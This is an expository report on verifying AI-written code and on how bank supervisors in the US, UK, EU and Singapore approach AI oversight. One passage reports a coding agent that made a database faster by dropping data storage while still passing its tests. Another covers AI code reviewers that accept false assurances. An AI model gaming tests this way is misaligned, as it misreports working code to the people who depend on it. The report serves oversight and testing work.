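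Suppose a team has two checks, and each misses 10 percent of faults. If the misses are unrelated, the second check catches 90 percent of what the first missed, and 1 percent of faults get past both.

Now suppose half of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a misread requirement. Out of 1,000 faults, 50 get past both checks for that reason. Each check also misses about 50 others independently, and two or three of those get past both:

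missed by both = 0.05 + 0.05² = 5.25%

Because these checks share a cause of failure, they let through more than five times as many faults as independent checks would. Adding more checks with the same weakness hardly helps.

| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if half of the misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

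A third check that also misses 10 percent of faults, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the 5.25 percent to about 0.5 percent.

Having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer gives less independence than engineers once hoped. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea with 27 programmers at two universities, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

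In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed an initial screen of 200 tests. They then ran each of the 48 programs on a million random inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if their failures had been independent. Many made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs, so changing the language did not remove the mistake.

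Voting still helped, as a majority vote of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of the three programs were wrong on each of those inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

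### One model for the code, tests and documents

If one model writes the code, the tests and the design document for the payment app, it can make the same mistake in all three, such as treating a missing reply as a failed payment. A reviewer who compares them will find that they agree, but this is weak evidence that any of them is right.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models. They collected faulty programs written by models, then had models write tests for them. A fault counted as found only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code found about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

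The fresh conversation helped because it left out the code. When the researchers supplied both the description and the code, the tests did only about two percentage points better than with the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to question its own tests, did not bring the tests up to the level of those written without the code.

Line coverage, a common measure of testing, is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. It would have hidden the difference, because it averaged over 95 percent for every model with either method. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage correlated moderately with how many bugs the tests caught, but only when a model had generated the tests from correct code. In one of its examples, a faulty program treated two identical pieces of text as different because it stored them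 in different formats, and tests generated from that program counted the wrong answer as correct.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that only about 3 percent of the tests that models generated from faulty code were useful for finding the bug. This is a share of tests, so it can't be compared directly with the 14 percent of faults in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues.

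Even at the 25 percent figure, the tests missed three-quarters of the faults. The researchers had left out the most obvious faults and used smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest agents may do much better. But in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-written tests caught at most about 30 percent of faults, even when the models were given explicit specifications and inputs that triggered the faults. A test can run such an input and still miss the fault if it expects the wrong answer.

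### What each method would catch

The next table applies seven common checks to the two hypothetical faults described earlier, the app that pays the rent twice and the pump that treats pounds as kilograms.

| Check | Duplicate payment | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Tests from the requirements by someone else | If the tester thinks of a lost reply | If the tester enters a weight in pounds |
| Property-based testing | If the simulated service can lose a reply | If the test compares the two units |
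| Mutation testing | Probably not | Probably not |
| Static analysis | Probably not | If the code labels its units |
| Comparison with an older system | Only if the old system handles lost replies correctly | No, if the old pump accepted only kilograms |
| Runtime limits and interlocks | If the service rejects repeated references | If a second calculation uses the converted weight |
| Staged release with rollback | If someone counts the debits | Perhaps, but only after a patient has received the dose |

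#### Tests by someone else

A tester who works from the requirements, without seeing the code, can catch places where a developer or an agent misread them. The tester will still miss whatever the requirements leave out, and may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. A different AI model could write the tests more cheaply, but the results from Nogueira and colleagues suggest it would share some of the first model's mistakes.

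People often leave out requirements that seem too obvious to write down. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a database that still passed the tests after a coding agent made it six times faster by no longer storing the data.

#### Property-based testing

An ordinary test checks one example. In property-based testing, a person states a rule that must always hold, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of cases to look for one that breaks it. For the payment app, the rule could be that one instruction causes at most one debit.

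The test needs a simulated payment service that can fail in the same ways as the real one. On each attempt, the simulation randomly does one of four things:

1. It rejects the request.
2. It loses the request.
3. It posts the payment and replies.
4. It posts the payment and loses the reply.

The test then counts the debits for each instruction. If the four outcomes are equally likely and the app retries once, the app will lose the reply to its first attempt and post the payment again on its second in one run in eight. The chance that 100 runs all avoid this sequence is about two in a million. The tool would report the sequence that broke the rule, even if the developer had never thought of it.

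Whoever writes the simulation still has to include the lost reply. If the agent that wrote the code also writes the simulation, it may leave out outcome 4 for the same reason as before. Jarmak describes a more systematic approach, in which testers stop a process at several points, including after it has changed something outside itself but before it has recorded the change. They then check that a restarted process does not repeat the action.

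An app that never paid anyone would satisfy the rule "at most one debit", so the team needs a second rule, for example that every accepted instruction eventually leads to a payment or a clear report of failure.

For the pump, a suitable rule is that the same weight must give the same flow rate in kilograms or pounds, apart from rounding. In the earlier example, 70 kg gives 13.1 mL/h and 154 pounds gives 28.9 mL/h, so the test fails. The tester does not need to know the correct rate. However, the rule would miss an error that affects both units equally, such as a missing conversion from minutes to hours.

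#### Static analysis

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They can find general kinds of fault, such as a database command that includes raw user input or a calculation that uses a value before the program has set it. If developers label each number as pounds or kilograms, the tools can also check units and block the build when code passes pounds to a calculation that requires kilograms. This check works however inattentive the reviewer is, but not if someone attaches the wrong label.

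These tools don't include a bank's business rules, so they won't flag a 360-day year unless someone has configured them to expect the 365 days specified in the contract. They also raise false alarms, which Liu and Gao cite as a main reason developers avoid the tools.

#### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults in code. A tool introduces a small deliberate fault, runs the tests, and records whether any fail. Suppose an infusion pump must reject rates above 50 mL/h, and the tool changes "above 50" to "50 or above". If every test still passes, no test checks that the pump accepts a rate of exactly 50 mL/h.

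Mutation testing, which makes small changes to code and checks whether the tests fail, can expose superficial AI-written tests, but it cannot show that their expected answers are right. Tests based on faulty code can score well because they fail whenever the faulty behaviour changes. The tool also alters only code that exists. For example, a pump's software might convert a patient's weight but not use the result in the dose calculation. The existing tests would fail if the tool changed the conversion factor or the dose formula, but none of them would reveal that the calculation ignores the converted weight.

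#### Comparison with an older system

A bank that replaces an old interest program can run both versions on the same month of accounts and compare every result. This would reveal differences of a fraction of a cent that someone reviewing a few statements would miss, provided the comparison includes totals or unrounded amounts. The comparison doesn't depend on written requirements, so it can catch changes to rules that nobody remembers.

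Agents can now do more than compare examples. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), they searched for a faster version of an existing program together with a proof that the two programs were equivalent.

Both methods treat the old program's faults as correct. The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25, so comparing their software would not have revealed it. An older system also can't be used to check a new feature.

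### Limits in the running product

Runtime checks act on the finished product, so they can stop a fault that every earlier check missed. The pump's dose check failed because it used the same wrong number as the calculation. But the agent had stored the correct weight, 70 kg, in the patient's record. A separate check that read the weight from the record would calculate that 28.9 mL/h delivers 11 mcg/kg/min instead of the prescribed 5, and could stop the infusion from starting. It would miss a weight the nurse had entered wrongly, because the record would contain the same mistake.

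A payment service can similarly refuse a second request with the same reference. Comparing only the amount and recipient would be less reliable, because a customer may have good reason to send someone $900 twice.

Designers also have to decide what happens after a limit blocks an action. Refusing to start an infusion is usually safer than starting it at the wrong rate, but suddenly stopping a drug that supports a patient's blood pressure could be fatal. In that case, the pump might have to keep running at the last confirmed rate and sound an alarm, and someone would again have to respond.

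Staged release limits the harm when the other checks fail. The bank gives the new version to a small group first, watches the results, and returns to the old version if something goes wrong. If 1 percent of the two million daily payments go through the new app, and the app debits one payment in 10,000 twice, the bank can expect two duplicates a day, with about an 86 percent chance of at least one on the first day. The bank will notice only if a program compares debits with payment instructions, because the app itself reports success.

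Returning to the old version does not undo payments already made or doses already given. Staged release is also a poor fit for urgent security fixes, because attackers can keep using the flaw in systems that have not yet received the fix.

### Formal verification

Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. In formal verification, a specification states precisely what the program must do, a proof shows that the program does it, and a proof checker confirms that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that people have to trust the checker, which is a small program, but not whoever wrote the proof.

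Machine-checked proofs are a good defence against mistakes that sound convincing. The proof checker rejects a wrong argument even when it might persuade a tired reviewer.

In *Lean* (2026), Leo de Moura, who created the proof language of the same name, describes an AI rewrite of the compression library zlib. He presents a theorem stating that compressing any input smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte), at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. No set of tests could try every such input.

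A specification can also leave out a lot. A program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem without compressing anything. Bugs can remain in code that the proof does not cover. *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that automated testing of the library with Claude found two bugs after 105 million runs, both outside the verified code.

#### What AI has verified

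Formal verification used to need years of expert work, so few companies could afford it. AI has changed this quickly. In the DafnyBench benchmark, researchers remove the hints that a verifier needs to complete a proof from a set of programs, and AI models try to restore them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate was about 68 percent in the original study and about 89 percent for the best single model in a later test.

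Agents now work on much larger projects:

| Project | Result |
|---|---|
| A small programming language, March 2026 | Ten agents built it in a weekend and proved 52 theorems about it |
| xv6, a teaching operating system, October 2026 | Agents helped two MIT researchers verify 6,657 lines of code in 102 days |
| Open-source libraries, October 2026 | Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries |
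| CompCert, a verified C compiler, November 2026 | Parallel agents moved it to Lean in six weeks |

In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026), de Moura reports that he wrote none of the roughly 7,400 lines in the first project. The fourth result, from *CompCert4Lean* (2026), involved an existing compiler that people had already verified in another proof language.

Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem on the libraries. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude's proofs ran to 180 million lines. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). These proofs concern security, so they would not show that a library calculates interest correctly.

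*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) gives the clearest account of what people still had to do. In its xv6 project, a checker verified the 1.6 million lines of proof, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not need to inspect them. But they designed the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would have crashed it.

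Their main theorem limits what the system may print after a user types a command. It does not guarantee that the system prints anything, just as "at most one debit" does not guarantee a payment. The researchers ran the system to confirm that it produces output. The theorem also does not rule out one program reading another's data, and it assumes that the proof checker and their hardware model are correct.

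Using several checkers can reduce dependence on any one of them. Lean has versions in different programming languages, and slides from Lean (2026) point out that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single version would catch alone. Lean's checker has had a bug, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, advises further testing before relying on AI-generated Lean code.

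#### What a proof leaves open

A high verification rate can mean little if the specifications are weak. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, tested this by rebuilding a published system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. Only 1.9 percent of the accepted programs had a proof tied to a separate specification, and 94.7 percent stated no condition that the result had to meet.

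The verifier worked correctly. It proved basic facts, such as that the programs would finish, but nobody had asked it to prove that their answers were right. The original system's example prompt didn't require that proof either, so the researchers blame how people report the results, not the system itself.

The researchers also give an example of a specification that is present but too weak. A program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0 and passes. In the researchers' own system, every proof referred to a separate specification, yet 11.5 percent of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 14.8 percent on another. Weak specifications probably caused many of these failures, though the tests could not identify the cause in each case.

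Proofs can also omit practical requirements such as speed and memory use. *AxDafny* (2026) reports verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty tasks, but only six of those solutions passed the ordinary tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and two used too much memory.

For the infusion pump, the specification might require the rate to equal dose × weight × 60 ÷ concentration. If it does not state that the weight is in kilograms, the faulty code satisfies it. A specification with the right units could still omit the lower limit that a children's ward needs. Validation could reveal that omission, but a proof could not.

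Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications. They work for a company that sells verification, but the results above support their claim. The change could still help reviewers, who can examine a page of rules more carefully than thousands of lines of code. That benefit shrinks if an AI system drafts the rules, because omission errors are then possible here too.

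Reviewers can test a specification as well as read it, by giving it wrong answers and seeing whether it rejects them. Vempaty and colleagues recommend reporting the results of this test alongside the verification rate. A specification that accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 is clearly too weak, and a reviewer can see this without knowing formal logic. For the pump, a nurse could supply the wrong answer.

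### AI reviewers

Liu and Gao found in October 2026 that AI reviewers can defer to a tool even though they do not get tired or face a long queue at the end of a shift. They gave models pairs of C or C++ functions, one with a known security fault and one with the fault repaired, along with notes in the style of a static analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others falsely described a missing safety check as present or an existing check as missing.

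The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 reviews. The researchers compared true and false notes about the same operations, so they could separate the effect of a false note from the effect of having a note at all.

True notes improved accuracy by only about two percentage points. The harm from false assurances was larger. The model deepseek-chat found 75 percent of the faulty functions with true notes and 64 percent with false assurances. Detection fell by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven models that the researchers added later. False warnings did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79 percent of the repaired functions instead of 67 percent, apparently because the warning led it to look for the check and find it.

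The model disputed 80 percent of the false warnings but only 28 percent of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79 percent of the false warnings and 76 percent of the false assurances. It therefore missed false assurances mainly because it accepted them without checking, which resembles a commission error by a human reviewer.

The researchers tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The next table shows the two most promising, with the percentage of faulty functions the model identified after it received false assurances.

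| Change | Model and functions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, functions used to choose the method | 64% | 82% |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, new functions | 38% | 45% (not significant) |
| Check each claim first, then show which ones the code contradicts | deepseek-chat, new functions | 54% | 66% |
| Check each claim first, then show which ones the code contradicts | qwen-plus, new functions | 78% | 84% (not significant) |

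The reworded prompt had excellent results on the functions the researchers used to select it, but did less well on other functions. A bank that tunes its AI reviewer's prompt on last year's bugs could be misled in the same way, so it should set some of those bugs aside for a final test.

Printing the relevant line of code beside a false assurance did not help, even though the line contradicted the assurance. Removing all assurances did not help either, and it made the model miss more faults when the assurances would have been true. Having the model reach a verdict before it saw the notes helped only a little. The separate check worked better, but it doubled the number of calls to the model.

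The false notes were artificial, and a model could disprove each one by reading a single function. A tool's real mistakes may be harder to detect. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the effect may be larger or smaller for the strongest current reviewers.

A coding agent's summary can contain the same kind of assurance, such as a claim that the code checks for repeated payments. The results suggest checking each claim against the code before the AI reviewer gives its verdict. Using a different model for the review from the one that wrote the code should also help, but it does not guarantee an independent review.

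A team can measure whether its tests and its AI reviewer fail independently by planting faults in a test copy of its code. Suppose each misses 10 of 100 planted faults. If they fail independently, about one fault should get past both. If five do, the AI reviewer adds much less protection than its 90 percent detection rate suggests, and the team can study those five to see what kind of check it still needs.

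## What do bank supervisors expect?

Bank supervisors expect banks to control the risks of AI, but US supervisors have set few specific requirements for generative AI or AI agents. Their main guidance on testing models does not cover coding agents or, in most cases, the software those agents write. Banks' general duties still apply, and examiners now routinely ask how people review AI output. European Union law is stricter about software changes, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have questioned whether human approval is the right safeguard.

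### Effective challenge

A bank cannot know in advance how many borrowers will default, so it uses a model to estimate the number. Model risk management is the bank's process for testing, approving and monitoring such models. For 15 years the US standard was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on complex models that underestimated how many investments could fail together, and the models received too little independent challenge.

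In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, called SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes "effective challenge", in which experts examine a model critically and bring about changes. They need enough knowledge to find the model's weaknesses, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

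Suppose a model predicts that 20 of 1,000 small-business loans will default within a year, but 35 do. If defaults were independent of one another, a result this bad would happen by chance less than once in 500 times. An expert then has to find out whether the model is wrong or a local recession hit many of the borrowers together. If the model is wrong, the expert also needs the authority to make the lending department stop using it.

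The three conditions would also help with AI output, because each is often missing. Staff at the drug maker Purolea seem to have lacked the knowledge to recognise the AI's mistakes, many of the changes AI agents made to open-source projects had no independent reviewer, and a reviewer lacks standing if a release can go ahead despite their rejection. Effective challenge reduces the risk of automation bias but does not remove it, because an independent expert can still trust a machine too much, as the experienced radiologists did.

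The guidance also recommends assessing models together as well as separately, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions and go wrong at the same time. Banks generally validate a model before using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete.

### What the guidance leaves out

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, as well as rule-based software that does not apply such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

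| System | Does the guidance cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model that estimates defaults | Yes | It applies statistical theory to produce an estimate |
| Machine-learning model that scores payments for fraud | Yes | It is AI, but neither generative nor agentic |
| Program that adds monthly interest to an account | No | It does simple arithmetic |
| Payment app | No | It follows fixed rules |
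| Coding agent that wrote the payment app | No | It is agentic AI |
| AI summary of a borrower's accounts | No | It is generative AI |

The guidance therefore does not cover the payment app that charged a customer's rent twice, or the agent that wrote it. The app would be excluded even if a person had written the same code. Because of this exclusion, a bank cannot rely on its model validators to catch the fault.

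The guidance does cover a coding agent's code if the agent programs the default model. Validators should then assess how the model was built as well as the theory behind it. A loan officer may also see a default score beside an AI-written summary of the applicant's accounts. The guidance covers the score but not the summary, even though the summary may be more persuasive.

The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. The agencies say that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The OCC also withdrew its own handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

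### Duties that still apply

A bank is still responsible for AI that the guidance does not cover. The agencies write that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls on such tools. They can also act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

The duties more relevant to the payment app concern software and customers. In its April withdrawals, the OCC kept its 2024 handbook for examiners on how banks develop, acquire and maintain systems. US law also requires banks to investigate and correct wrong electronic transfers that customers report. Customers get their money back this way only after someone notices the second payment.

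Supervisors may find it hard to use their power to act against unsafe practices before a serious failure. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed a definition of "unsafe or unsound practice" as part of an effort to focus supervision on material financial risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Suppose the app duplicates 200 payments a day, each for $900, so the bank wrongly takes $180,000 a day from its customers and will have to return it. That is serious for a customer whose account is now empty, but a large bank can easily absorb it. Under a definition based on harm to the bank's finances, an examiner might struggle to treat the weak testing behind the error as unsafe.

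### What examiners ask

Supervisors can influence banks by asking questions, even without a specific rule to enforce. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026), citing a Reuters story based on three unnamed sources, reports that by July 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination. Examiners asked how banks limited what a model could do, how they organised human review, and whether they had a kill switch. They also asked who could step in during a failure and whether the bank could disentangle itself from a supplier whose system had been compromised. The agencies treated this mainly as fact-finding and did not require particular practices.

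A bank can describe a well-organised review process even if its reviewers approve nearly everything. Better evidence of whether the review works would be how many planted errors the reviewers caught, or how long they spent on each approval. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, June 2026) reported that bank leaders were starting to worry about bored employees missing the mistakes of models that are usually right. A description of the process would not reveal this complacency.

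State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, including many far below the $30 billion threshold. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September 2026 the agencies' umbrella organisation published a guide to examining banks' use of AI. The guide includes questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and risk tiers for sorting different uses. For a small bank, it may have more practical effect than the federal guidance.

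### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for the kinds of AI that the April guidance had left out. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) follows a presidential executive order in using "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, whether or not they are more capable than people.

The OCC's supervisory framework for bank examiners sets no requirements. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI. Banks will probably read it closely anyway, since it lists what an examiner may consider. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. As with any human approval of AI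 output, the note does not show how closely that person checked.

#### Risk tiers

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests that a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much authority the bank gives the system, and the degree of human oversight, rather than how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

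This approach suits automation bias better than the April guidance's definition of a model, because people can rely too much on even a simple system. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), an account by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision. The next table applies some of these factors to two hypothetical uses.

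| Factor | Coding agent that changes the payment app | AI summary for a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of one error | It may affect everyone who uses the app | It affects one applicant |
| Reversibility | The bank can restore the old code, but must also find and refund the wrong payments | A wrongly refused applicant may never come back |
| Autonomy | High if the agent can release its own code | Low if the officer makes the decision |
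| Volume | A few changes, but millions of payments | Perhaps dozens of summaries a day |

The bank would underestimate the coding agent's risk if it counted only the number of changes or treated the agent as a drafting tool. The text the agent drafts inside the bank becomes software that moves money.

The OCC's examples of business uses include credit decisions, payments, fraud detection, customer service and operations, but not writing software. The OCC makes clear that the list is incomplete. An examiner could reasonably apply the framework to a coding agent, particularly one that can change payment software. A bank could also argue that the agent is an ordinary development tool, though that would be harder if the OCC named coding agents among its examples.

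#### Approval, monitoring and testing

Section 2.3 of the framework covers human approval and monitoring. As Morrison Foerster explains, it distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each output, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and can intervene. The person on the loop needs the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. How closely people are involved may depend on the consequences, how autonomous the system is, how many cases the system handles, and whether the bank can undo the system's actions.

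Giving employees the practical ability to intervene is harder than giving them permission. An employee who is allowed to stop the payment app still cannot intervene in duplicate payments that the screen does not show.

The performance monitoring component covers both average results and rare events that could cause serious harm. This matters because an average can hide automation bias, as it did in Skitka's experiment.

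Under the testing component, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may vary with how important the use is. For payment code, independence could mean that the agent that wrote the code does not also write the tests. Frequency matters because a supplier can update the model behind a coding agent at any time. If the bank tested the agent in March and the supplier changed the model in April, the March results may no longer reflect how well the agent works.

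### The United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, is stricter on model risk than the US agencies. Its main document on the subject, Supervisory Statement 1/23 (SS1/23), took effect in May 2024. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, describes it as a live supervisory expectation "with enforcement bite". The PRA has not added rules specific to AI, but in October 2025 it met 21 firms to discuss how to apply SS1/23 to AI and machine learning, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025).

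The US guidance excludes generative AI, but the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of how SS1/23 applies to generative models, their prompts and the components that fetch documents for them. Payment code that makes no estimates still falls mainly under a bank's software controls.

UK officials have left open the option of going further. The Bank of England promised a parliamentary committee, in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that it would monitor the use of AI and not hesitate to act "when justified". Breeden and Woods wrote in *Letter from Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods to Chancellor* that they intended to hold further discussions with firms during the year.

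The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is more directly relevant to AI-written software than the US guidance, and unlike that guidance it is binding law. It has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must record, test, assess and approve changes to their systems before and during release, and verify them in a controlled way. At least once a year, they must also test the systems that support critical or important functions. DORA's detailed rules require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request and carry it out.

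These requirements apply whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Under the independence rule, a developer who tells an agent to change the payment app should not be the only person who approves the result. DORA cannot ensure that the second person reads the code, or that the tests include a lost reply. The EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 that cover generative AI and AI agents as well as older kinds of AI. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and judge the importance of each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Reliance is especially relevant to automation bias, because a system that officially only advises may in practice determine the outcome if staff nearly always agree with it.

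| Rules or guidance | Status | Does it apply to AI-written payment code? |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance of April 2026 | Not binding | No |
| OCC framework | Resource for examiners | Possibly, through the coding agent |
| UK SS1/23 | Supervisory expectation | Mainly if the code is part of a model |
| EU DORA | Binding law | Yes |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Proposed in November 2025 | Through the coding agent, as a use of AI |

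### Doubts about the human in the loop

In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, questioned the use of a human in the loop to govern AI. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported that they suggested it was more important for someone to retain overall accountability.

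At three meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025, banks and insurers had already described the idea of a human in the loop as "challenged by the rise of agentic AI", according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Several suggested putting more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. In February 2026, a member of the Bank's AI consortium, a group of outside experts and industry staff, warned that errors could become more numerous and harder to detect as firms used more AI. The member thought firms might need to monitor a system's individual components in real time, not only its final output. These were participants' opinions, not the Bank's policy, and many participants worked for firms that would save money if they needed fewer reviewers.

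Arithmetic supports their concern about scale. If an agent closes 10,000 fraud alerts a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the checks take about 83 hours, which is more than ten people can do in eight hours without a break. Thirty seconds is also too short to investigate a suspicious account, and much of this checking would therefore be a formality.

If an agent handles 10,000 alerts a day and gets 1 percent wrong, staff who thoroughly check a random sample of 200 can expect to find two of the 100 errors. Sampling is a good way to measure the error rate, but it leaves the other 98 errors in place. A bank that replaces approval with sampling therefore needs other controls to stop the most harmful errors, such as a rule that the agent cannot close alerts above a certain amount.

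Some consortium members worried that shutting down a system with a kill switch could also stop payments across the financial system. For the payment app, a switch that disables only the automatic second attempt would prevent duplicates while letting most payments through. Designers have to build such a switch before the failure, so they must first consider how the app might fail.

Firms could also use AI to oversee AI. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that some members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, were experimenting with this. It also reports that IOSCO noted rising concern about control and accountability. A second AI system can examine every case, but Liu and Gao's code reviewers accepted many false assurances, so the second system may not judge the first one's output independently.

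A bank may need both accountability and approval because they address different problems. An executive who must answer for failures has a reason to pay for good tests and enough staff, but will not notice that a particular customer has paid rent twice. A reviewer whose approval is required can catch that mistake if they can see it.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB)'s *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published for comment in June, offers financial firms 12 voluntary practices and names coding assistance among the uses of AI. The practices still include human oversight, suited to how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable a system is. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) notes that the successful cases in the draft kept meaningful oversight for important decisions and those that affect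 customers.

In its response to the draft, Certavixx Technologies agreed that people cannot continuously monitor AI at scale. It added that oversight can fail sooner, when it still formally exists but automation bias has reduced it to routine approval. A supervisor would find this failure hard to see because every output still has a human's name beside it.

### Flexible guidance or a gap?

The argument for flexible guidance is strongest where the technology is changing fastest. Supervisors designed SR 11-7 for statistical models, whose developers can usually explain how inputs lead to outputs. Participants in the Bank of England's meetings considered that approach untenable for increasingly complex AI. The American Banker piece criticises the new guidance but accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful use of them. The American Bankers Association welcomed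 the change, saying it made room for responsible innovation, and the OCC (2026) presented it as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks.

The evidence on human review is another reason for caution about detailed rules. A rule requiring a person to approve every AI output would be easy to write and audit, but it could lead banks to spend money on approvals that catch few errors, when independent tests or limits on payments would protect customers better.

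Critics reply that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. American Banker argues that examiners may still ask a bank how it tests and challenges its AI, but the bank has no agreed standard for a good answer. The problem grows when several AI agents work in sequence, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner and an independent validator, while a chain of agents may have neither. The article cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21 percent had a mature way of governing them.

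Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, describes how a bank can approve an AI tool and still have a gap in its oversight. One employee deploys the tool and assumes that the hard work is finished, while another questions its output and considers how each answer will affect a customer. The first employee's assumption is a form of organisational automation bias, because the bank's approval of the tool replaces checks on its output.

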